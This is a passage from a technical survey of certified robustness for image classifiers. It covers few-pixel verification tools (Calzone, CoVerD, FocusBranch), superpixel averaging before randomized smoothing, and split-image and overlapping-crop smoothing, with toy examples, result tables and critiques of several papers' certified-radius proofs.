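2. Use these figures to choose the size k of the first sets, and the size of the replacements if a set fails.
3. Cover the image with sets of k pixels and verify each one.
4. Cover each failed set with smaller sets and verify those, repeating as necessary.
5. If a set of only t pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example.

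The exact solver uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents the network as linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables for the states of its ReLUs.

The choice of sizes in step 2 uses dynamic programming, which solves the smallest cases first and builds on them. In its simplest form, the expected time to settle a set of k pixels is

T(k) = c(k) + (1 − p(k)) × the smallest value of N(k, j) × T(j) over all j < k.

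Here c(k) is the time for one call, p(k) is the success rate, and N(k, j) is the number of sets of j pixels needed to cover a set of k. This formula tends to be optimistic because a set inside a failed set is more likely to fail than a random set of the same size.

Suppose a linear classifier labels the seven-pixel image with a margin of 1.0, and the attacker can change at most two pixels (t = 2). Changing pixel 1 can lower the margin by up to 0.5, pixel 2 by 0.4, pixel 3 by 0.3, and each of the others by 0.05. Six of the seven sets pass. The set {1, 2, 3} fails because changing all three pixels can lower the margin by 1.2, but the attacker can't change all three. Calzone would split this set into {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which all pass, so it would need ten checks instead of the 21 needed to check every pair separately.

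In the original tests, with t up to 5, Calzone usually finished within a few minutes, but the hardest cases took a few hours. Giving the whole problem to an MILP solver was already impractical at t = 3.

### CoVerD

Covering every group of five pixels in an MNIST image (t = 5) with sets of 50 pixels takes at least 1.15 million sets. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* introduces CoVerD, which reduces the verification work by choosing a better initial covering.

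Some of the most efficient coverings come from finite geometry, but they exist only for particular numbers of points. For example, one geometry has 4,369 points and 4,369 planes of 273 points each, and any three points lie on a common plane. To handle other image sizes, CoVerD matches the image's pixels to some of the points and deletes the rest. Any three pixels still lie on a common plane, but the planes now contain different numbers of pixels.

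With 784 pixels, this geometry gives 4,369 sets averaging 49 pixels. A design in which every set has exactly 49 pixels would need at least 4,448 sets.

Several geometries are possible, and building them all to compare them would take too much time and memory, so CoVerD calculates the mean and variance of the set sizes from a formula. In the example, each point lies on the same number of planes as any other point, and each pair of points lies on the same number as any other pair, so the mean and variance don't depend on which points remain. The standard deviation is about 6 pixels. CoVerD combines such predictions with sampled success rates and times, picks the covering with the lowest expected time, and generates its sets as it needs them. It refines failed sets as Calzone does.

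CoVerD was tested on networks that classify MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with a limit of up to five hours per image. It was up to 5.1 times as fast as Calzone on average and raised the largest t from 5 to 6.

### Bounding t changes without freeing every pixel

Calzone and CoVerD verify boxes, which let all k pixels in a set change together even though the attacker can change only t. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes much of this over-approximation.

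Linear bound propagation ends with a linear function of the input. When at most t pixels can change, the minimum of this function is its value on the original image minus the t largest drops that individual pixels can cause. A colour pixel's drop is the sum over its three channels. In the seven-pixel example with t = 2, the two largest drops add up to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is less than the margin of 1.0, so one calculation on the whole image replaces the ten checks. A box containing all seven pixels would allow a drop of 1.4, which is too large to certify the image.

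The paper also describes the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains every permitted image. It is the overlap between the box and a shape like an L1 ball, stretched so that moving a pixel all the way to black or white counts as one unit. The stretched shape has sharp corners that extend outside the box, so using it alone allows a drop of t times the largest single amount, or 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 in the example, which is just enough to make the proof fail. It allows this larger drop even though its volume is close to the hull's. For seven pixels and t = 2, the shape is only 6% larger than the hull, and the two volumes become nearly equal as the number of pixels grows.

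Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the tighter bound to CoVerD. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the bound made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

The bound is older, and the auto_LiRPA library already included a version of it. Deng and colleagues found that this version certified some images that already had known adversarial examples within the limit. The method is sound, but the code assumes every input is between 0 and 1, and some of the test networks use rescaled inputs.

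### How FocusBranch divides the choices

With a covering design, the verifier must prove robustness for sets of pixels that contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, published in November 2026, can also fix only some of the changed pixels and let the others be anywhere in the image.

Each subproblem, or *node*, has a focus set S and a level l. It contains every image with at most t changed pixels, of which at most t − l are outside S. In an example from the paper, an image has eight pixels, t = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, so at most two changed pixels can be outside S. Pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 can therefore change together, but pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 cannot, because 2, 4 and 5 are all outside S.

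To bound a node, FocusBranch adds the l largest drops inside S to the t − l largest among all remaining pixels. It applies this rule to the neurons inside the network as well as the final margin, so a tighter restriction on the pixels improves the bounds at every layer.

If the bound is too loose, FocusBranch divides the node in one of two ways:

- **If S has exactly l pixels**, it creates a node for each pixel outside S, adding that pixel to S and raising the level by one.
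- **If S has more than l pixels**, it replaces S with smaller sets that cover every choice of l pixels from S. In the eight-pixel example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair from the original focus set, so three nodes replace one.

Once S has t pixels and l = t, the first kind of division is no longer possible, and an MILP solver decides the case.

The seven-pixel image shows the first kind of division with t = 3. The three largest drops add up to 1.2, so the bound for the whole image is inconclusive, and FocusBranch creates a node for each pixel. If pixel 4 is one of the changed pixels, the largest total drop is 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.95, so every attack involving pixel 4 is safe. The same holds for pixels 5, 6 and 7. Sets containing any of these four pixels need no further check, so only {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} remain at the next level and {1, 2, 3} at the last.

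FocusBranch therefore bounds 12 nodes instead of checking all 35 triples. In this linear example, changing pixels {1, 2, 3} can flip the label. In a neural network, the bound might have overestimated the drop, so the exact solver would check whether the label can actually flip.

On an MNIST image with t = 5, proving the node for a single pixel certifies all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that include it. Such proofs are harder, though, because the other four changed pixels can be anywhere in the image.

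FocusBranch chooses the starting level separately for each image. It samples nodes with different levels and focus-set sizes, estimates how often they succeed and how long they take, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted total time. Starting at level t with the whole image as the focus set reproduces CoVerD with the tighter bound.

### FocusBranch against the earlier tools

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, using 100 images for most of them and 10 for the two hardest. They left out images that the network misclassified or that had a known adversarial example within t pixels. Each remaining image had a limit of 30 minutes on four graphics processors, or an hour for the largest network.

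| t | Cases | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

*Three of the 950 proofs come from earlier runs on other hardware.*

The original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases at t = 5, only one of them on a fully connected network. Its time limit was a tenth of the one used in CoVerD's own tests, so this count understates what it can prove with more time.

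At t = 3, the two leading tools proved almost the same number of cases, but FocusBranch was often much faster. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, it averaged 4.7 seconds, compared with 232.2 seconds for CoVerD with the tighter bound.

Some of the advantage comes from *batching*, which means bounding many nodes at once on a graphics processor. CoVerD with the tighter bound can't do this. In a second test, mostly at t = 5 and 6, both tools ran on a single graphics processor without batching.

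| Networks | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the tighter bound | FocusBranch's speedup on cases both proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5 times |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1 times |

The new way of dividing the problem therefore helps mainly on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always started at level t, where it works like CoVerD. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of pixels. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere in the image, each neuron's bound can correspond to that pixel being at the most damaging point in the neuron's own patch, so leaving pixels free makes the bounds much looser.

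Small differences between the tools aren't reliable, because timing noise affects the plans they choose. On one network at t = 5, FocusBranch proved 15 cases in the first single-processor run and 18 in a repeat, while CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 18 and then 12. The results also depend on the choice of networks, since training had made five of the six fully connected ones more robust to L0 attacks, which generally makes proofs easier.

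Both kinds of division contributed. On one of those five networks at t = 5, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases. It proved 49 with only the first kind and 56 with only the second. FocusBranch completed 92.6% of all its proofs without the MILP solver. On its own, an MILP solver proved 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 1,599, and none on the convolutional networks.

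### What the proofs say about the L0 radius

These proofs cover the whole image and the original classifier, so they can be compared directly with attacks. On the 1,000-neuron network, which had no special L0 training, FocusBranch certified 91 of 100 test images at t = 3, 47 at t = 5 and 13 at t = 6. At t = 5, another 21 correctly classified images had neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. Between 47% and 68% of the 100 test images are therefore robust to five-pixel changes.

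For some images, FocusBranch proved that no change to t pixels could flip the label, and the MILP solver found an adversarial example that changed t + 1 pixels, so the L0 safe radius is exactly t + 1. DeepGame's attacks on other MNIST networks changed 6.11 pixels on average, so proofs for five or six pixels reach the range where attacks start to succeed.

Larger networks and colour images are still difficult. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine cases at t = 3, taking 13 minutes on average. On CIFAR-10, where three pixels contain nine colour values, it proved four of five cases.

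## Averaging pixels within superpixels before randomized smoothing

The L0 proofs in the last section certify the original network, whereas Goli and Farnia use a partition to build a new classifier that is easier to certify. Randomized smoothing needs a network that can recognise very noisy images, so their method first removes some of the noise by averaging the pixels in each superpixel.

To classify an image, the system repeats these steps many times and returns the most common label:

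1. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every dimension.
2. Divide the noisy image into superpixels.
3. Replace each pixel with the mean of its superpixel.
4. Classify the result.

### How much noise averaging removes

If a region S of |S| pixels is chosen without looking at the noise, the noise in its mean is the sum of |S| independent Gaussian values divided by |S|. The sum has variance |S|σ², and dividing by |S| divides the variance by |S|², to σ²/|S|. The standard deviation therefore falls from σ to σ/√|S|. With σ = 0.5 and 25 pixels, it falls to 0.1.

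Reducing the noise in each pixel doesn't always help the classifier. Averaging the toy image within rows lowers the noise in each pixel from 0.5 to 0.35, but it also gives both pixels in a row the same noise. Their errors add up instead of partly cancelling, so the row sums are exactly as noisy as before. The next table compares the original toy classifier with two others that each use only two pixels. Each cell gives the value at σ = 0.5 without averaging, then with averaging within rows.

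| What the classifier compares | Margin | Noise in the margin | pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row sums | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.841, 0.841 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Pixels 2 and 4 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.50 | 0.664, 0.841 | 0.21, 0.50 |
| Pixels 1 and 3 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.50 | 0.839, 0.841 | 0.49, 0.50 |

The original classifier gains nothing because it already uses all the information in the row averages. The second classifier gains a lot because averaging reduces the noise and raises the margin. For the third, averaging removes noise but also much of the contrast between pixels 1 and 3, and the two effects almost cancel.

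A neural network trained on clean photographs may be closer to the second case, because fine-grained noise disturbs it even when the large shapes are still visible. But averaging also erases any detail smaller than a superpixel.

### What an attacker can still change

Averaging weakens some adversarial changes as well as the noise. If an attacker darkens pixel 1 by 0.4 and brightens pixel 2 by 0.4, the mean of the top row stays the same, so averaging removes the change. If the attacker darkens both by 0.25, the mean also falls by 0.25, so averaging doesn't weaken the change.

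For a fixed partition, Goli and Farnia state this as a guarantee. Let A be the matrix that replaces each pixel with its region's mean. The averaged noisy image depends on a perturbation δ only through Aδ, so the label stays the same whenever

‖Aδ‖₂ < R,

where R is the usual smoothing radius, with pA and pB now describing the whole system, including the averaging. This certified set is larger than a ball. It contains changes of any size that cancel within every region, such as the one to pixels 1 and 2 above, which has an L2 length of 0.57.

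An attacker can avoid this cancellation by changing every pixel in a region equally. Averaging then leaves the change δ unaltered (Aδ = δ), so the guarantee covers only changes with L2 norm below R. The certified radius therefore grows only if averaging makes the network more confident. With σ = 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA, raising pA from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the radius from 0.64 to 1.16.

The σ in the formula for R is the standard deviation of the noise added to the image, not of the smaller noise left after averaging. Suppose every region has |S| pixels. The noise in each mean then has standard deviation σ/√|S|, so the certified radius for the list of region means shrinks by a factor of √|S|. But the smallest image change that shifts a mean by a given amount shifts all |S| pixels by that amount, so its L2 length is √|S| times as large, which cancels the reduction in the radius.

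Cohen and colleagues had already used a fixed partition of this kind in a proof about image resolution. They start with a smoothed classifier for small images and build one for images twice as wide and twice as high. The new classifier adds twice as much noise, averages each 2×2 square and passes the result to the old base classifier. It makes the same predictions with twice the certified radius. But the larger image has four times as many pixels, so a perturbation that changes every pixel by a given amount also has twice the L2 norm. The doubled radius therefore covers the same uniform change in brightness as before.

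For some example images, Goli and Farnia used only 1,000 noisy copies to estimate the radius. That sample size limits the radius to about 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence, no matter how confident averaging makes the network.

### The theorem for partitions that depend on the image

When the partition depends on the image, Goli and Farnia's guarantee (Theorem 2) multiplies the certified bound by 1 − ρ, where ρ is an upper limit on how fast the averaging matrix can change.

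Superpixels have no such limit, because the matrix jumps whenever the partition changes. The theorem measures the jump by the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the number of regions changes, the jump is exactly 1.

In the earlier Felzenszwalb example, darkening pixel 4 by 0.02 splits one region into two. This requires ρ to be at least 1/0.02 = 50, which makes 1 − ρ equal to −49. Images closer to the threshold require a larger ρ, with no upper limit.

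Restricting images to 256 brightness levels doesn't solve the problem. Adjacent levels differ by about 0.004, so if changing one pixel by one level alters the number of regions, ρ must be at least 255.

The proof in the appendix also doesn't match the theorem. The theorem multiplies the certified radius by 1 − ρ, but the proof divides it by 1 + 3ρ. The theorem's factor is larger than the proof supports whenever ρ is between 0 and 2/3. At ρ = 1/3, for example, the theorem keeps two thirds of the radius, but the proof supports only half. The theorem also limits only ‖Aδ‖, whereas the proof limits the full length of δ.

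The proof also assumes that the image and the perturbation each have an L2 norm of at most 1. Even the toy image has a norm of 1.22. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28, so the assumption excludes nearly all ordinary photographs unless their pixel values are scaled down.

### Making the grouping part of the classifier

The repair, as noted earlier, is to make the grouping and averaging part of the base classifier. For a noisy image z, that classifier is

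F(z) = f(A(z)z),

where A(z) is the averaging matrix for the superpixels of z. The certified radius is then the usual R, whatever the norm of the image.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, use the same argument for a neural network that removes noise before classification. They stress that the certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together, not to the original classifier. Similarly, the radius here applies to the smoothed version of the whole superpixel system, so a user who deploys only the original network has no certificate.

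Goli and Farnia describe grouping the pixels of the noisy image, and their experiments calculate the radius as σ times the confidence score, without the factor 1 − ρ. If their code regroups the pixels of every noisy copy, as in this repair, the standard theorem justifies the radii they report, and Theorem 2 isn't needed.

The repair loses the extra protection of a fixed partition. A pixel change that would cancel out when averaged within the old regions may now move the regions' borders, so the certificate covers only the ball of radius R.

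### Why the clean image cannot supply the regions

The certificate could be false if the superpixels are found only once, in the image before noise is added, although this would be faster and give neater regions. The smoothing theorem covers a single function, but finding the regions separately for the original and attacked images means that a different function is used for each.

The Felzenszwalb example shows how badly this can fail. The algorithm treats the clean toy image as one region, so averaging gives all four pixels the same value in each noisy copy. The rows always tie, so the toy classifier labels every copy bottom-lit. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure would certify a radius of about 1.9.

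Now an attacker darkens pixel 4 by 0.02. The deployed system divides the altered image into two regions, one for each row. The top row leads by 1.02, and the noise in that margin has a standard deviation of 1.0, so about 85% of copies are top-lit. The label flips after a change about one hundredth the size of the certified radius.

Computing the regions from each noisy copy prevents this error, but the standard procedure would then have to segment 100,100 noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a graphics processor. If a superpixel algorithm took 50 milliseconds per copy on one processor core, it would add about 83 minutes.

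One can also find the regions in one noisy copy and average a second copy within them. An attacker's change shifts both copies, so the certificate must account for both. If the copies have independent noise of standard deviation σ, one can treat them as a single input with twice as many dimensions. The attacker's change is √2 times as long in that input, so the certified radius is R/√2. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, proves guarantees for more general systems in which later steps adapt to earlier noisy views. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends their approach to image denoisers that work in many steps.

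### Noise can shape the superpixels

The reduction from σ to σ/√|S| assumes that the regions don't depend on the noise. Superpixels found in a noisy image violate this assumption because the algorithm groups pixels of similar colour, and some pixels look similar only because their noise is similar.

Suppose four pixels in a uniform grey area receive noise of +0.5, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.4. Averaging within a fixed partition that pairs the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth cancels all the noise. An algorithm that groups the noisy pixels by brightness pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth. The noise then averages to +0.45 in one pair and −0.45 in the other, so almost all of it remains.

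Larger regions don't necessarily fix this. If an algorithm splits a large uniform area into brighter and darker pixels, each group's mean stays about 0.8σ away from the true grey level, however many pixels it contains.

Real superpixel algorithms also use position, which limits this effect, especially in SLIC with a high compactness setting. The formula σ/√|S| therefore probably overestimates how much noise superpixels remove. The certificate remains valid because pA is measured on the complete system.

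### Results on four datasets

Goli and Farnia tested their method with standard pretrained ResNet-18 networks. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for each superpixel algorithm and for ordinary randomized smoothing.

| Images | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | No averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.9 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
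| ImageNet, ten classes | 68.7 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 58.52 |

All three algorithms improved certified accuracy on all four datasets, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Quickshift did best on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where Felzenszwalb's method did best.

The gains depend partly on the measure used. The paper also reports an F measure, which usually combines precision and recall. On ImageNet, SLIC's certified accuracy was ten points above the baseline, but its F measure was only one point above it, at 66.8. Felzenszwalb's method had the lowest certified accuracy of the three algorithms but the highest F measure, at 77.9.

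The ImageNet test used only ten of the 1,000 classes, to save computation. Random guessing would score 10% on ten equally common classes but 0.1% on the full set, so these results can't be compared with those for full ImageNet.

A column labelled "average superpixel size" probably lists the number of superpixels. Its value for SLIC on CIFAR-10 is 231, which is close to the 250 regions requested. Regions of 231 pixels would divide a 1,024-pixel image into only four or five pieces. For SLIC on ImageNet, the value is 1,230, which is much closer to the 1,000 regions requested than to the average size of 50 pixels given in the text.

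If these are superpixel counts, a CIFAR-10 superpixel has about 4.4 pixels on average and an ImageNet superpixel has about 41, assuming 224×224 images. For fixed regions of those sizes, averaging would reduce the noise by factors of about 2.1 and 6.4. But the improvement was larger on CIFAR-10, so noise reduction alone doesn't predict the gain.

### The number of superpixels and the amount of noise

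Averaging over too few superpixels removes details that the classifier needs, but with so many that each contains about one pixel, the method becomes ordinary randomized smoothing. Goli and Farnia found that the best number varied between datasets.

They also found that superpixels helped more at higher noise levels, until the noise became so strong that the classifier's accuracy fell sharply. This would be expected if averaging introduces its own error, because at low noise the lost detail can outweigh the small amount of noise removed. In other examples with a ResNet-101, the method seemed to work best on pictures with simple shapes and clear groups of similar pixels.

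Choosing these settings separately for each image would cause the same problem as using regions computed from the clean image. Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for every input. The rule for choosing the number of superpixels must also be part of the fixed function F, so it can depend on the noisy copy but not on the clean image.

### Comparison with noise training and learned denoisers

The table of results doesn't include a radius or a noise level, so the certified accuracies are hard to compare with those of other methods. It's also unclear how the baseline network was trained. "Standard pre-trained" suggests training on clean images only, which seriously handicaps randomized smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without training on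 noisy images.

Superpixels might therefore help mainly because the baseline was not trained on noisy images. A fairer test would also include a noise-trained network and a learned denoiser. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers for classifiers that had been trained only on clean images, and found that training a denoiser to preserve the classifier's label worked better than training it only to reproduce the original pixels. Superpixel averaging doesn't use the classifier's label, but it needs no training.

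Diffusion models provide stronger denoisers. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in an image, so a system can subtract the prediction in one step and classify the result. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without further training, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5.

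The denoised images still differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reduce this mismatch by searching for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, then training the classifier on those images. The next table gives the certified accuracy (%) of 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

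| Training and denoising | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean images, denoiser trained for the classifier | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Noisy images, no denoiser | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Clean images, diffusion denoiser | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on randomly noised, denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
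| Fine-tuned on hard denoised images | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

*The first two rows come from Salman and colleagues, the third from Cohen and colleagues, and the rest from Hedayatnia and colleagues.*

The radius determines how the superpixel results on CIFAR-10, 51.9% to 55.0%, compare with those of other methods. At 0.25, they would be below the 61% that noise training achieves without a denoiser. At 0.5, they would beat noise training and come close to the first fine-tuned diffusion system. At 1.0, they would beat every method in the table.

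The 35.1% baseline allows a rough estimate of the radius. If that network performed like the noise-trained one, the radius would be between 0.5 and 0.75, and superpixels would be competitive with fine-tuned diffusion denoising. If it performed like the clean-trained network, the radius would be below 0.25, where the other methods certify at least as much as they do at 0.25. These estimates are imprecise because the networks differ, but they show how much the comparison between methods depends on the radius and the training method.

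Recent work still uses learned denoisers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, builds its base classifiers with diffusion denoising. On full ImageNet at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62% with a pretrained classifier and 74% after training on hard denoised images. They tested only 100 photographs, so each percentage has a standard error of four to five points.

*Soft Super-Pixel Partitioning for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, hgoli02's follow-up to the superpixel method, provides code for a soft variant that stabilizes pixels near the borders between regions. If each pixel can belong partly to several regions, the averaging matrix can change continuously, which removes the jumps that prevent Theorem 2 from applying to ordinary superpixels. The theorem would still require ρ < 1. The standard smoothing theorem has no such condition, and under it soft regions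 affect the certified radius only by changing the classifier's confidence.

Fine-tuning may be a more promising improvement. Superpixel averaging turns photographs into patches of flat colour, which a standard network rarely sees in training. For diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.0% to 42.8%. Fine-tuning on noisy images averaged within superpixels could help in the same way, and the smoothing theorem would apply unchanged.

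## Classifying parts of an image separately and combining the votes

Superpixel averaging gives the classifier one simplified picture. A system can also classify several partial pictures and combine the answers. Each such system is a new classifier, like the column-voting toy classifier in the first section.

### Two interleaved half-images

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split an image into two sub-images. One sub-image takes one diagonal of every 2×2 block of pixels, and the other takes the opposite diagonal. The toy image becomes {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each sub-image of a photograph is still recognisable.

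The system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both halves, enlarges them to the original size and classifies each with its own network. It then adds the two networks' class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, describes a different method.)

To find the certified radius, suppose the networks return the top class with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and write z₁ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(p₂). In the worst case, a single rival gets all the remaining probability, so the top class wins only while its two probabilities add up to more than 1. A change of L2 length a in the first half can lower p₁ to Φ(z₁ − a/σ), and a change of length b in the second can lower p₂ to Φ(z₂ − b/σ). Because Φ(−t) = 1 − Φ(t), these add up to 1 exactly when the two values in brackets cancel. The label can therefore flip only if

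a + b ≥ σ(z₁ + z₂).

The attacker wants to reach this total with the shortest change to the whole image, whose length is √(a² + b²). If the total has to be 1, putting it all in one half gives a length of 1, but putting 0.5 in each gives 0.71. An equal split is always cheapest, so the certified radius is

R = σ(z₁ + z₂)/√2.

If each half has a radius of r on its own, the combined system has a radius of √2 × r. The combined system can have a positive radius even when one half favours the wrong class. For example, with σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4 for the correct class, the radius is 0.73.

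In practice, p₁ and p₂ are lower confidence limits, and the certificate relies on both being correct. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the certificate has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

### What the halves lose

On the toy image, the upper and lower pixels in each half differ by 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels each half top-lit with probability 0.76, and the formula gives R = 0.5. Ordinary smoothing also gives R = 0.5, but with a probability of 0.841. The factor √2 exactly offsets the lower probability for each half, because the toy classifier uses every pixel equally and each half has only two pixels.

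A network gains if its confidence falls by less than this. For example, if it returns the top class on 99% of noisy whole images, it needs to do so on more than 95% of noisy images of each half.

Xia and colleagues mostly use the factor √2 to reduce the noise. Halves with σ = 0.18 can reach about the same maximum radius as whole images with σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 76.2% to 83.4%. If the noise stays the same, the missing pixels can lower accuracy. At σ = 0.5, one pair of CIFAR-10 networks scored 55.3% on halves, compared with 64.3% on whole images.

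The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. Each entry is the better result from two noise levels, which are 0.25 and 0.50 for whole images and 0.18 and 0.36 for halves. Consistency training penalises a network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image.

| Images | Training | Input | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | Whole | 60.5 | 42.4 | 22.2 | 9.9 |
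| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | Halves | 65.8 | 50.2 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | Whole | 67.1 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | Halves | 70.2 | 59.2 | 37.2 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | Whole | 58.6 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | Halves | 61.0 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | Whole | 58.9 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | Consistency | Halves | 61.6 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 35.2 |

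The gains are largest at radius 0.5 and small beyond 1.0. The ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so each has a standard error of about two points.

The paper also reports that classifying image halves with more noise certifies up to 29% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, while classifying whole images certifies none. The whole-image result is zero because ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at the test's setting of σ = 0.5. With more noise, ordinary smoothing can certify larger radii, as in the ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues.

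The paper's largest gains come from a diffusion denoiser. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet. But the system recombines the two noisy halves before denoising, so each network's input depends on both halves, which the derivation above doesn't allow. Xia and colleagues argue that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, but don't prove it.

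If both networks depend on the whole noisy image, the full change to the image can lower both probabilities, and the proof supports a radius of only σ(z₁ + z₂)/2, which is smaller than the reported radius by a factor of √2. The 56.7% certified accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 then holds at radius 0.53, where ordinary smoothing does about as well. On ImageNet, the method is still about three points better than ordinary smoothing near that radius.

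### Dimension and more than two parts

Xia and colleagues motivate the split with a known limit on ordinary smoothing. In d dimensions, the certified radius is at most about 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share pA of the noise. They conclude that splitting the image into two parts, of m and n dimensions, replaces the factor 1/√d with the more favourable 1/√m + 1/√n.

For equal halves, however, 1/√m + 1/√n is 2.8/√d, which falls at the same rate as 1/√d. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so for a fixed σ the limit is about 5σ for ordinary smoothing and about 7σ for two halves, in any dimension. The split improves the limit by a factor of √2, however large the image is.

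Ettedgui and colleagues argue that such dimension limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. Testing the base classifier with several noise distributions gives more information than pA alone, and enough of them would bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the exact radius. In their general proof, the number of distributions needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

For k parts, the formula σ(z₁ + … + zₖ)/√k can give too large a radius. Suppose three networks each return the top class with probability 0.999, and the attacker has to bring the total down to 1.5. Lowering all three probabilities to 0.5 takes a change of length 5.35σ, which is the radius the formula gives. Leaving one part alone and lowering the other two probabilities to about 0.25 takes only 5.32σ, so a certificate based on the formula would be false. Xia and colleagues find that the optimisation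 problem is no longer convex for more than two parts, and they don't give a radius for that case.

A weaker certificate, which works for any number of parts, uses a base classifier that picks one part at random and classifies it. This classifier returns the top class with the average probability p̄. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers random base classifiers, so σΦ⁻¹(p̄) is a valid radius. In the three-part example, this radius is 3.09σ.

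### Overlapping crops

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) classifies overlapping crops with one existing network, without further training. For ImageNet, it resizes each image to 256×256 pixels and takes up to 16 crops of 224×224. It adds noise to the crops, then takes the mean or maximum of the network's scores for each class across the crops. After many rounds, it puts the share of rounds won by the top class into the standard smoothing formula.

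Taking the mean worked best. On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1.0, the average certified radius rose from 2.204 to 2.931, which the paper reports as a 32.9% gain. The gains were 14% at σ = 0.5 and 8% at σ = 0.25.

These averages seem to leave out misclassified images, although the paper's definition counts them as zero. At σ = 1.0, no radius can exceed about 3.8, and the method classified at most 55% of images correctly, so an average over all images could not exceed 2.1. Certified accuracy, which avoids this problem, was 47% at radius 2.0 for the mean of 16 crops and 23% for ordinary smoothing.

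The radius itself has a more serious problem. The smoothing theorem applies if the system adds noise once to the original image and takes all the crops from that noisy copy. The published algorithm instead adds separate noise to each crop, and averaging the crops cancels much of that noise without moving the decision boundary.

The toy image shows how large the error can be. If 25 "crops" each contain the whole image and σ = 0.5, the noise in one crop's margin has a standard deviation of 1.0, but the noise in the average of all 25 has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The true margin of 1.0 is five times as large, so almost every round returns top-lit. As a result, 100,000 rounds certify a radius of about 1.9, even though an L2 change of 0.5 flips the label.

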